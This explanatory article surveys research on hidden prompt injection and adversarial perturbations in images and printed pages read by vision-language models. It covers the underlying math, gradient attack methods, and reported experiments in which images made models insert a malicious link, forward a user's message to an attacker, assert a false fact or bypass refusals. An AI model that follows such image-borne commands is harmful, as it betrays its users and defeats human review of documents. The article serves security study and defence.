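# Hidden instructions in images and printed pages: what vision-language models read and human inspectors miss

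## How a vision-language model reads a page, and what a human check assumes

A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. People use such models to summarise scanned letters, pull figures out of invoices, answer questions about contracts and operate software from screenshots. Researchers have known since 2014 that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can control an image classifier's output. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that started the field, a classifier labelled several photographs correctly, then called them all ostriches after a tiny change to each. NVIDIA's tutorial *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* applies the same technique to vision-language models. Because these models write text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, the wrong answer can be anything the model is able to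 write.

Pages of text are a particular problem because people treat reading them as a check. A clerk might read a letter, find nothing odd and pass it to a model for processing. Whether the clerk knows what the model will take from the letter depends on how the model turns the page into an answer.

### From scan to answer

A flatbed scanner set to 300 dots per inch turns a typed A4 page into a grid of about 2,480 by 3,508 pixels. The file stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and doesn't store the letters as text.

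The software around the model first resizes this grid. PaliGemma 2, the small open model in NVIDIA's example, takes squares of 224 by 224 pixels in the version used there, and at that size a full page of type is a grey blur. Models for document work accept larger images. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of size in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* by placing written commands in page images and giving them to the open model Qwen3-VL-8B at several widths. Widening the page from 704 to 1,280 pixels raised the rate at which the model carried out one kind of command by more than 25 percentage points. Some shrinking algorithms also reveal patterns in specially prepared images, as Paubox's *New AI attack uses hidden prompts in images to steal user data* explains in an account of work by the security firm Trail of Bits. A person who inspects the original file therefore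 sees a different picture from the one that reaches the model.

Next the model cuts the image into square patches. In PaliGemma 2 there are 256 of them, each 14 by 14 pixels. The model's vision encoder produces a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each patch. At every layer, the encoder mixes information from the other patches into each embedding, so the embedding for a piece of blank margin can contain some information about a sentence elsewhere on the page. A projection then converts the embeddings into the format that the language model uses for words. PaliGemma 2 joins the converted image embeddings to those of the typed question and feeds the whole sequence to its language model, Gemma 2, which processes them all in the same way. The language model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the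 answer is complete.

Liu and colleagues measured how far the mixing goes. They blocked the language part of Qwen3-VL from using the positions that held a command. When the document was typed text, the share of runs in which the model appended the code that the command requested fell from 90.63% to zero. When the document was a page image, the share fell only from 53.13% to 46.88%. It reached zero when the researchers blocked the entire page. They also kept the command's position blocked and replaced the embeddings of the rest of the page with those from a page whose command named a different code. The model's responses then exactly matched those it gave to the other page. In this model, at least, deleting the embeddings under a suspicious line would not remove its command from an encoded page.

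Older document software first runs optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of text into characters, and passes on only the characters. *OCR-free* models, which *Counterfeit Answers* (2025) attacks, take the page image and a question and write the answer directly. Many services that accept PDF files extract the text stored in the file without looking at the page. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found 25 ways to make that stored text differ from the visible page, and each of the seven commercial services they tested was vulnerable to at least 12. A service can also change its method without notice. Google's Gemini 3 web chat resisted all 25 in files of up to 80 pages but was vulnerable to 21 at 120 pages, probably because it had switched from page images to stored text. Printing a page and scanning it again leaves only the pixels, which removes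 the stored text and every trick that depends on it.

### One row for orders and data

Liu and colleagues give the situation a compact form. Let S be the operator's standing instructions, Q the user's question, D the document and A a command that an outsider has inserted into it. R turns the document into page images and M is the model. The answer is then

$$y = M(S,\; Q,\; R(D \oplus A))$$

where ⊕ means insertion. For a page on paper, R becomes the print-scan channel: everything that happens to an image between the file sent to the printer and the file made by the scanner or camera. Only S and Q have any authority to direct the model. But M receives all of it as one row of embeddings. Markers in the row do show where the user's message starts and where an image begins and ends. A marker is one more item in the row, though, and its force depends on what the model learned in training. Zhang,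 Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, contrast this with database software, which parses its input by a fixed grammar and can therefore keep data from running as code. A language model has no such grammar.

Text in an image can be the whole request. *Cure or Poison?* (2025) put the question in black text on a white strip under each picture and gave the model no typed text. Zhang and colleagues found that all six models they tested followed a lone instruction nearly every time, whether it was typed or in an image. When a typed instruction conflicted with one in an image, the models favored the typed one by a factor of between 2 (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 300 (Kimi-K2.6). In one such conflict, the typed instruction was to give the word "HELLO" and the one in the image was to give "GOODBYE".

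Zhang and colleagues attribute this preference to the training that teaches models to follow instructions, which uses almost entirely typed examples. They have decent evidence for this. The preference is largely absent in base models, which have not yet had that training, and it weakens when researchers fine-tune a model on harmless instructions in images. It therefore offers some protection today, but developers could unintentionally erode it by training a model to work from images.

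The amount of protection depends heavily on the model and the command. Liu and colleagues put the same commands into documents as typed text and as page images, with a standing instruction to treat the document as untrusted. Some commands told the model to append a marker to its answer, and others told it to replace the answer with a fixed phrase. The table shows the percentage of responses in which the model carried out the command.

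| Model | Append, typed text | Append, page image | Replace, typed text | Replace, page image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8 | 5.0 | 98.7 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0 | 47.3 | 30.6 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 1.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

The tested models treat instructions differently depending on where they come from, but not reliably. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, from the security vendor Trend Micro, attributes the problem to language models being unable to distinguish genuine user input from injected prompts, which is too strong for Haiku 5.5 in this test. The low figures in the image columns don't mean that the models failed to read the pages. GPT-5-nano could transcribe about half of the append commands on the page images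 but carried out none of them. Gemini carried out append commands every time once the user's typed message permitted it, though the pages were unchanged. A persistent attacker gains from the models' unreliable treatment of sources. In a separate test on Qwen, trying up to eight wordings shrank the gap between typed text and page images for append commands from 37 percentage points to 3.

Both studies put their commands in ordinary type that any reader of the page would have noticed. Zhang and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who manipulate the image itself. Their results bear on how much authority a model gives to text in an image, but do not settle whether anyone can hide that text from a reader.

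### Perturbations, access and kinds of attack

One way to hide something in an image is to change its pixels very slightly. Write x for the original image as a long list of pixel values, and δ for a list of changes of the same length. The altered image is

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i$$

An adversarial perturbation is a δ that someone has computed to make a model err. The bound ε is the perturbation budget, the most by which any pixel value may change. A typical budget is 8/255, which lets each value move by at most 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, or about 3% of the range. A mid-grey of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136, and white paper at 255 can darken to 247. Each change is small, but the attacker chooses all of them together, and even a 224-by-224 image has 150,528 values.

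The budget limits the size of the change, but whether a person will see it also depends on contrast, background and viewing conditions. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (Nagaraja, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same notation, but its δ is faint lettering. In one setting, the letters are 20 steps brighter than the background. This far exceeds a budget of 8/255, but it changes only the pixels that form the letters, whereas a computed perturbation may change every pixel and look like slight noise.

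An attacker's access to the model determines what they can compute. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and internal values, and can work out which way to nudge each pixel to make a chosen answer more likely. NVIDIA's tutorial does this with a photograph of a red traffic light and the fixed question "should I stop or go?". PaliGemma 2 first answers "stop", but by the eighth round of small adjustments "go" has the higher score. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. A common workaround is to compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, an open model that stands in for the closed one, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on a model it wasn't computed for.

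Attackers also have different goals. In prompt injection, they get a model to follow an instruction placed in material it was given to process. The instruction is hidden if it is in an image and a person looking at the image does not notice it. In a misperception attack, the perturbation makes the model see different content but gives it no instruction. The traffic light is one example, and an invoice on which the model finds the wrong total would be another. A jailbreak gets a model to produce material that its developer trained it to refuse, and the person attempting it is often the user. Treating these attacks as the same causes confusion. The literature on jailbreaks generally treats images as a weak spot, because harmful requests that a model refuses as typed text often succeed as pictures. Zhang and colleagues found that injected instructions work less well as pictures than as text.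 They reconcile the two findings by treating refusal and instruction-following as separate behaviours, both weaker when the input is an image.

For the clerk with the letter, jailbreaks hardly matter. Hidden instructions and misperception do.

### The secure-page assumption

The clerk's check assumes that a person who has read a printed page knows everything it will convey to a model. For paper, this assumption is implicit in practice. Several published tools and proposals come close to making it in related settings.

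In Liu and Ming's view, the strongest defence they assess is turning PDF pages into images before a model reads them, provided that a service does this consistently. The model or OCR system then "observes the same pixel representation as the human". This is right for tricks that use stored text, but the human and the model may still get different content from those pixels, and Liu and Ming do not claim that they get the same content.

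Dangerzone, a program that turns risky documents into safe PDFs for journalists, applies the same idea more literally. In Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Making electronic documents safer to work with*, its developer Micah Lee compares the process to printing a document and scanning it back in. According to the foundation, what remains is the content shown on the screen, "nothing less and, crucially, nothing more". This is true of malware, which is what the foundation means, because a picture of a page has no code left to run. But a perturbation is part of the picture, so it remains after the conversion.

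Courts face the same question when a filing contains text that software reads but the judge doesn't see. *When a filing says one thing to the judge*, a blog post from the vendor Thomson Reuters, proposes, "Flag it, show it, let the human decide." This works if the human can see what the software shows.

While building *PhantomLint*, a detector for hidden text, Murray (2025) found that OCR can read text too faint for people to see. The tool searches the stored text for passages that look like instructions to a model, then runs OCR on an image of the place where each passage should appear. The OCR stands in for human sight, and the tool flags suspicious words that the OCR does not find. But the OCR software could read lettering at brightness 254 on a background of 255, so Murray had to blur low-contrast areas first. That one-step difference in brightness is an eighth of the usual perturbation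 budget. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) reports the opposite mismatch in images where two texts overlap, one in thin outlines and one in soft shading. People can read both texts, but the models read only one.

These are digital images, and a one-level change in brightness is unlikely to survive printing. An attacker can overturn the assumption for paper only if four things are true, and each needs its own evidence.

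**A small change can carry an instruction.** In NVIDIA's traffic light example, a small change to the image switched the model's answer from one word to another, for a question the attacker knew in advance. A hidden instruction in a letter has to work whatever the clerk types, and it may have to produce a whole sentence or an action. A misperception attack is easier, since making the model misread one digit may be enough.

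Most commercial models are closed, so attackers can't inspect their internals. Nagaraja and colleagues used only black-box access to get GPT-4-turbo to follow text in photographs, succeeding in up to 64% of attempts when they made the text hard to see. But adding text to an image requires no knowledge of a model's internals, so this result is weak evidence that perturbations computed on a surrogate model would work on a closed one.

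*Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images* points out that printing and scanning degrade a perturbation, so it has to be stronger from the start. The attack in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) generally needed such large changes to survive on paper that the OCR program Tesseract rejected the images as too noisy. The researchers did get one printed and scanned word through, which Tesseract read as a word with the opposite meaning.

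**People miss it.** This requirement is hard to meet on paper, because a change strong enough to survive printing is also easier to see. The same image has to meet all four requirements, so an attack on the clerk can't combine the invisibility of a perturbation that works on screen with the strength of a coarse one that works on paper. SecurityWeek's *Attackers Could Exploit AI Vision Models Using Imperceptible Image Changes* describes work at Cisco on images whose instructions are too degraded for a person to read but which a model will still follow. A person can still notice marks they can't read. A clerk who finds a grey smear across the foot of a letter can put the letter aside and ask where it came from.

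## Why small pixel changes can act as instructions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found their perturbations by search. For an image x and a wrong label l of their choosing, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the classifier f answer l:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^n$$

Here n is the number of pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. For AlexNet, the classifier that labeled the altered images as ostriches, the average change was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps. In one small network for handwritten digits, computed changes averaging 0.058 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors.

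Szegedy and colleagues pictured the altered images as rare "pockets" that random sampling almost never hits. Other early explanations blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple weighted sums.

### Many small changes in one direction

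Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results. A perturbation δ changes the score by the sum of all the products $w_i\delta_i$. An attacker with budget ε gets the most out of each value by raising it by ε where the weight is positive and lowering it by ε where the weight is negative. The score then shifts by

$$\sum_i w_i\delta_i = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

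and no other change within the budget shifts it further. The budget per pixel stays the same however large the image is, but the sum gains a term with every extra value.

A colour patch of 14 by 14 pixels has 588 values. If every weight has a size of 0.001 per brightness step, half of them positive and half negative, and ε is 8 steps, the aligned change shifts the score by 588 × 8 × 0.001, or about 4.7. If a coin toss decides each direction instead, most of the changes cancel. The average shift is then zero, and the typical shift is 8 × 0.001 × √588, or about 0.19. The aligned change therefore has about 24 times the effect of random noise of the same size. It would lower a score of 2 to −2.7, while the noise would leave it close to 2. For a whole image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same calculation gives a factor of about 388.

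Equal weights are the best case for the attacker. If the sizes of the weights follow a bell curve, the factor for the patch drops to about 19, and if one weight is much larger than the others, it approaches 1. White paper also limits the attacker, because a value of 255 can only go down. On a blank white patch, the attacker can use only the half of the values that need darkening, so the shift falls from 4.7 to about 2.4, which is still enough to turn a score of 2 negative.

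The size of the change an attacker needs can also be calculated from the score. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a change that exactly reverses a linear classifier's score by moving every value by twice the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. For the patch with a score of 2, this is 6.8 steps per value.

The first step in the usual vision encoder is a set of weighted sums over each patch, so the argument is exact there. But the encoder computes hundreds of sums from the same 588 values, and a change that aligns with one set of weights is close to random noise for most of the others. Goodfellow and colleagues note the same limit for classifiers with several labels. Changing one number is much easier for an attacker than producing a particular embedding.

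For deeper networks, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with the gradient, which gives the slope of the model's error with respect to each pixel value. Their *fast gradient sign method* moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the error:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x J(x,y)\right)$$

where J measures how wrong the model is about the correct label y. A single step of this kind raised the error of a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. It also made a nonlinear digit network wrong on 89.4% of images. The budget was a quarter of the brightness range, which is easy to see, although people can still read the digits. For a photograph of a panda, a budget of 0.007 was enough.

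Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether alignment matters more than size. Training the digit network on images with random noise of the same size left its error on the attacked images at 86.2%, while training it on aligned changes reduced the error to 17.9%. The model responds to whatever matches its weights best, even when something else in the image is far more visible. They call this effect "accidental steganography", after the craft of hiding messages in pictures.

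### What the linear account leaves out

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted, but later work has challenged it. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means they compute one weighted sum in one small region of possible images and a different sum in the next. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) calculated exactly where these regions begin and end along the line from an image to its attacked version. If the linear explanation were literally true, both images would lie in the same region. Instead, the line crossed many regions, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction.

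A network could cross many regions and still have nearly the same slope in each, but the measured slopes along the way differed from the slope at the original image by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks were also more linear than ordinary ones, with up to five times fewer regions along the same distance. This counts against the theory that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

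The test used small networks for digits and thumbnail photographs. Many small changes still add up when they all push the output in the same direction, but the result undermines the idea that one slope, measured at the original image, describes the whole path to the attacked image.

The linear account also has little to say about why a network would give weight to patterns that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that such patterns are real and useful. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it goes with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst allowed change:

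$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\,f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Some features meet the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards a network for using them anyway, since it rewards only accuracy.

In their main experiment, they took photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, and perturbed each one until a network put it in a wrong class. They then labelled each photograph with that wrong class, so a person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary photographs, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% by guessing. In a harder version, they gave every class a fixed wrong label, so a network that relied on anything a person could recognise in the pictures would give wrong answers. The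 new network still classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. It can only have learned this from the perturbations, so they must contain information that distinguishes cats from dogs in ordinary photographs.

This could also explain why perturbations transfer between models. Two models trained on similar data will pick up similar fragile features, so a perturbation that changes those features will affect both. Consistent with this, Ilyas and colleagues found that the network designs that learned most from the perturbed pictures were also the ones the original perturbations fooled most often.

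Researchers still disagree about how much of the problem fragile features explain. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite perturbations that fool a network without using any such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that if fragile features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. This objection matters here because many vision encoders learn from pictures and captions instead of a fixed list of labels. A third account attributes the problem to geometry. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues proved for one simple artificial dataset that a model's error rate limits how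 far, on average, an ordinary input can be from the nearest input the model gets wrong. Theorists are still publishing on the question, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

Fragile features may be partly recognisable to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) found that averaging the perturbations from several networks for the same image cancels much of the noise and reveals recognisable shapes, in one case a frog. If the same holds for printed characters, a perturbation that makes a model read a 3 as an 8 might contain faint traces of the missing strokes. This is a guess, because those experiments used photographs of objects.

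### Two goals for the attacker

Since a vision-language model can write anything, an attacker has to decide what to aim for.

One option is to choose the output text. Let the target be a sequence of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_L$ and let Q be the user's question. The attacker looks for the perturbation that makes this sequence most likely:

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} \; \sum_{k=1}^{L} \log P\left(t_k \mid Q,\; x+\delta,\; t_1,\dots,t_{k-1}\right)$$

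Each term is the logarithm of one token's probability, given the question, the altered image and the tokens before it. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so long targets are hard to produce. If a model gives each of 100 target tokens a probability of 99% and samples according to these probabilities, it will produce the full sequence only 37% of the time.

The formula contains Q, the user's question, which the person preparing a letter doesn't know. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by optimising over many questions at once. They had ChatGPT write questions about each image, along with answers that fitted the image but had the slant the attacker wanted. They computed one perturbation from 40% of these pairs and tested it on the rest. When shown an altered share-price chart, the open model LLaVA described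 the stock favourably or unfavourably, depending on the perturbation, while still answering the user's question.

The other option is to ignore the output and aim at the embedding. Write E for the vision encoder and z for an image with the content that the attacker wants the model to see:

$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} \; \left\| E(x+\delta) - E(z) \right\|_2$$

This attack requires only the vision encoder, not the user's question or the language model's weights, because the language model receives nothing from the image except its embeddings. If two images had identical embeddings, the model would treat them identically whatever the user asked. This matters because developers often build on vision encoders that others have published.

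Ilyas and colleagues used an objective of the same form, without the limit on pixel changes, to build some of their training pictures. They adjusted one photograph until a classifier's internal representation of it matched its representation of another photograph. With an ordinary classifier, the result still looked more like the starting photograph. A model's internal representation of an image can therefore change a lot while the image's appearance hardly changes.

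The target can also be text. Some vision encoders are trained with a text encoder so that an image and its caption have similar embeddings. An attacker can then change the pixels to bring the image's embedding closer to that of a chosen sentence. But this training usually uses one embedding for the whole image, while many vision-language models use a separate embedding for each patch. A close match on the whole-image embedding therefore doesn't guarantee that the patch embeddings will convey the intended content to the language model.

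An attack that targets an embedding can also do no more than the image it imitates. If an attacker makes a harmless letter match a letter with a printed command, even a perfect match has no more effect than the printed command would, and Liu and colleagues found that several commercial models mostly ignored commands in page images. This limit hardly matters for misperception, where the attacker only wants the model to read the other page's figures. An attacker who targets the output text directly avoids the limit but needs access to the whole model.

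The standard method for both goals is *projected gradient descent*. The attacker runs the model on the current image and computes a slope for each pixel value, which shows whether raising or lowering that value would bring the goal closer. The attacker then changes every value by a small step in the better direction. Any value that is now more than ε from the original is moved back to the limit, which is the projection. The attacker repeats the process with the new image. Recomputing the slopes each time lets the method work on a function with as many bends as Sotoudeh and Thakur found.

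In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (NeurIPS 2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues report that projected gradient descent failed to make LLaVA produce exact sentences. I would not read much into that failure. Their Vision-language model Manipulation Attack replaces the hard limit on pixel changes with a smooth curve and carries over momentum from earlier steps.

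Without either change, their method still produced the target text from another open model, Phi-3, in 71% of attempts, compared with 96% with both changes. Zhang and colleagues also used projected gradient descent successfully on LLaVA, though they aimed only to slant the answer, not to dictate every word.

### Inputs that nobody can type

Typed text reaches a language model through a fixed table that gives each token one embedding. A user can choose the tokens and their order but can't enter an embedding that isn't in the table. Developers with access to the model's internals can bypass the table by placing a few extra embeddings in front of the user's text and adjusting them by gradient descent until the model does a task well. Such a sequence is called a *soft prompt*, and it needn't correspond to any words.

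An outsider normally can't enter a soft prompt, but an image makes this possible because the language part accepts whatever embeddings the vision encoder produces. With a budget of 8, each of the 588 values in a mid-grey patch can take 17 levels, so the patch has 17⁵⁸⁸ possible versions, a number with more than 700 digits. A model's token table, by comparison, has at most a few hundred thousand entries. The attacker can still reach only the embeddings that the encoder produces from images close to the original, so an image is a more restricted soft prompt than the ones developers use.

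Two findings from Zhang and colleagues support this view. Their perturbed images made LLaVA answer in Spanish or French, which it didn't do when they typed the same instruction. They suspect that the images restored abilities of the underlying language model, Llama, that LLaVA had lost in later training. The three models they tested also couldn't read even plain black words on a white background in an image, so the perturbations can't have worked as faint writing.

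These models are old and fairly weak. A current one would answer in Spanish if somebody asked, so the finding that an image can outdo a typed instruction may not carry over. For document checks, it matters more that a hidden instruction needn't consist of letters. Such a perturbation contains no words, so neither a magnifying glass nor OCR would find any.

### The theory in the NeurIPS paper

Wang and colleagues go further and claim to prove that changes to an image distort a model's output more than changes to the text of the prompt. Their argument uses the *certified radius*, the size of change within which the model's next token is guaranteed to stay the same. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most likely token when the input contains random noise, and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. For images with noise of strength σ, and for text with word substitutions governed by a parameter ω, they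 use

$$R_{\text{image}} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

$$R_{\text{text}} = \max\left\{\frac{1}{2\omega}\log\frac{p_A}{p_B},\; -\frac{1}{\omega}\log(1-p_A+p_B)\right\}$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. They conclude that the image radius is always the smaller one, so that a smaller change to the image is enough to alter the output.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these formulas. If σ and ω are both 1 and the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the image radius is 0.253 and the text radius is 0.223, which is the opposite order. A smaller σ restores the claimed order, but σ measures image noise and ω describes word substitutions, and the argument doesn't establish how the two scales relate. The extra assumption that the encoder has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1 doesn't help either, because the constant limits how much the encoder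 can magnify a change without showing that it magnifies any.

Even a correct proof would establish less than the paper's title suggests. The theorems cover only the first token of the answer, and they apply to a smoothed model, whose output is an average over many noisy copies of the input, rather than to the model people use. A smaller certified radius also means only a weaker guarantee of safety. It doesn't show that an attack exists just beyond that radius.

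Wang and colleagues also found that random noise in the image altered the models' output probabilities more than replacing words in the prompt with synonyms did. But synonyms are chosen to preserve meaning, and an attacker who can edit the text would have little reason to use only synonyms. The results of Wang and colleagues' own attack are better evidence. Its average success rate was about 90% on four open models to which they had full access.

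### Storing a message and steering a model

An A4 page has enough pixels to hide a detailed set of instructions as encoded text, though hidden instructions need not work this way. At 300 dots per inch, the page has about 8.7 million pixels. At one bit per thousand pixels, that is 8,700 bits, or about a thousand characters at eight bits each.

Those characters are useful only to a reader that knows which pixels hold the bits and how to turn the bits back into letters. Researchers have built decoders that recover hidden data from printed pictures, but a vision-language model has no such decoder unless someone trains it to decode the data. Shrinking the page also reduces how much data it can hold. At the same density, the 224-by-224 image that PaliGemma 2 receives would hold 50 bits, or six characters.

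An image doesn't have to hold the message in this sense to steer a model. Wang and colleagues got four models to respond with the full name of the NeurIPS conference when asked to describe an image. The models could already write that name, so the perturbation only had to make each of its tokens the most likely next one. The page's storage capacity is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can make a model do.

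A perturbation's ability to steer models is limited because it exploits one model's particular response to pixels. Wang and colleagues report that their perturbations transferred poorly to models with a different architecture and became harder to compute as the target text grew longer.

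## Experiments with full access to the model

The researchers in this section had white-box access, the best conditions an attacker could have. Most of their attacks succeeded, but the success rates depended heavily on what the researchers wanted the model to do.

### Early demonstrations

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, tried three ways of putting an instruction into a picture. They first wrote it as ordinary text, which didn't work on the two open models they used, LLaVA and PandaGPT. They then tried to give the picture the same embedding as the typed instruction. This also failed, because the parts that process images and text come from different models and don't produce similar embeddings.

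The third method used a perturbation that made the model give a chosen first reply. When the user asked for a description of the picture, the model produced a reply saying it would always follow a certain instruction, such as talking like a pirate. Because a chatbot's earlier replies are included in its input with each new question, the model followed the instruction in later answers. Anyone who read the first reply would have seen the instruction. Bagdasaryan and colleagues set no limit on the size of the perturbation and didn't try to make it hard to see. They published a few sample conversations but no success rates.

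*Jailbreak in Pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023) tested hidden prompt injection both directly, with the attacker as the user, and indirectly, with an image that reaches someone else. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) compared the early attacks and listed *Jailbreak in Pieces* as reporting results on jailbreaks but not measurements across a range of user questions. Attacks in several of the studies in this section also made open models comply with harmful requests, often in more than 80% of attempts.

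### A fixed sentence, a copied message and a false fact

Bailey and colleagues measured how well a single image works when the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. They attacked a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA and set it three tasks besides jailbreaking. In the first, the model had to answer every request with the same sentence, which directed the user to a malicious website. In the second, it had to write a command for an e-mail tool that would send the user's message to the attacker. For both, they computed the perturbation on 52,000 typed instructions and tested it on 1,000 others.

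The third task was to make the model treat a false statement as true. The researchers typed an instruction saying that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome and recorded the probability the model gave each possible next token in its answers. They then adjusted a picture until the model gave similar probabilities without the typed instruction. The test had 20 questions whose answers depend on where the tower is, such as which river runs beside it.

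The table shows the percentage of successes at each perturbation budget. An unaltered image scored zero on all three tasks.

| Budget | Fixed sentence | Copied message | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4/255 | 94 | 80 | 0 |
| 8/255 | 99 | 73 | 5 |
| 16/255 | 99 | 90 | 10 |
| 32/255 | 100 | 96 | 40 |
| No limit | 100 | 100 | 85 |

The fixed sentence never appeared at a budget of 2/255 but appeared in 94% of answers at 4/255. For the false fact, even at 8/255 the image succeeded on only one question out of 20, while the typed instruction succeeded on all 20. In their abstract, Bailey and colleagues report success rates above 80% for every type of attack and describe the perturbations as small, but for the false fact only the image with no limit on its changes exceeded 80%.

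A likely reason for the gap is that the fixed sentence serves the attacker's purpose whatever the user asks, so the perturbation can override the question completely, while the false fact requires a different answer to each question. The fixed sentence is easier to produce, but a clerk would notice it because it has nothing to do with the request.

Each percentage appears to describe one trained image. A score of 99% on 1,000 instructions therefore shows that the image worked for nearly any request, but gives little evidence of how many other images would work equally well.

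Bailey and colleagues also confined the changes to a square patch, with no limit on the changes inside it. A patch covering 7% of the picture produced the fixed sentence in 95% of tests if it always appeared in the same place. When its position varied at random, it had to cover 51% of the picture to do as well. A logo on a letter is a natural place for such a patch, but its position shifts slightly with each scan. Random placement anywhere in the picture is a much harsher test, so the result doesn't show how much a small shift would matter.

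### Answers that fit the picture but carry a slant

In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang and colleagues tried to keep the model's replies from revealing the attack. They computed each perturbation from answers that ChatGPT had written in a chosen tone or language, or from a chosen political view.

The researchers used 15 photographs from two standard collections, with 100 questions for each. If fewer than 80% of ChatGPT's answers had the intended slant, they generated a new set. They held back 60 questions per photograph for testing, or 900 for each goal. The limit on changes to each pixel was 32/255, four times the usual 8/255. The three models were MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, all open and released in 2023.

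In the first of two controls, the model received the clean photograph and the question. In the second, it also received a typed instruction to answer in the desired way. An outside attacker couldn't supply this instruction, but it shows how well the model follows such instructions. The table gives the percentage of answers that met the goal, in the order clean photograph / typed instruction / perturbed photograph.

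| Goal | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 18 / 61 / 44 | 13 / 68 / 41 | 11 / 36 / 43 |
| Negative tone | 16 / 16 / 33 | 3 / 25 / 5 | 26 / 2 / 18 |
| Informal style | 1 / 60 / 18 | 2 / 2 / 36 | 7 / 99 / 21 |
| Spanish | 0 / 79 / 80 | 0 / 1 / 21 | 0 / 1 / 37 |
| French | 0 / 77 / 79 | 0 / 8 / 31 | 0 / 5 / 36 |
| Republican slant | 0 / 22 / 45 | 0 / 27 / 18 | 0 / 13 / 27 |
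| Democratic slant | 0 / 15 / 38 | 0 / 37 / 15 | 0 / 10 / 37 |
| Advertisement | 0 / 36 / 51 | 0 / 9 / 33 | 0 / 1 / 49 |
| Attacker's link | 0 / 11 / 22 | 0 / 9 / 25 | 0 / 1 / 31 |

The table leaves out three goals (a neutral tone, formal style and English) because the models met them in 63% to 100% of answers without any attack.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the perturbed images work about as well as typed instructions and sometimes better. The perturbed image outperformed the typed instruction in 20 of the 27 comparisons above, partly because the models were bad at following typed instructions. For example, InstructBLIP answered formally 94% of the time with no instruction, but only 13% of the time when the researchers asked it to be formal.

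The clean photograph is a better baseline, and compared with it, the perturbation raised the share of positive answers by 26 to 32 percentage points on the three models. Results for a negative tone were inconsistent, with a gain of 17 points on MiniGPT-4, a gain of 2 on LLaVA, and a loss of 8 on InstructBLIP. The link, which appeared in 22% to 31% of answers, is the strongest evidence in the table because a clean photograph never produced it and the researchers counted only exact matches.

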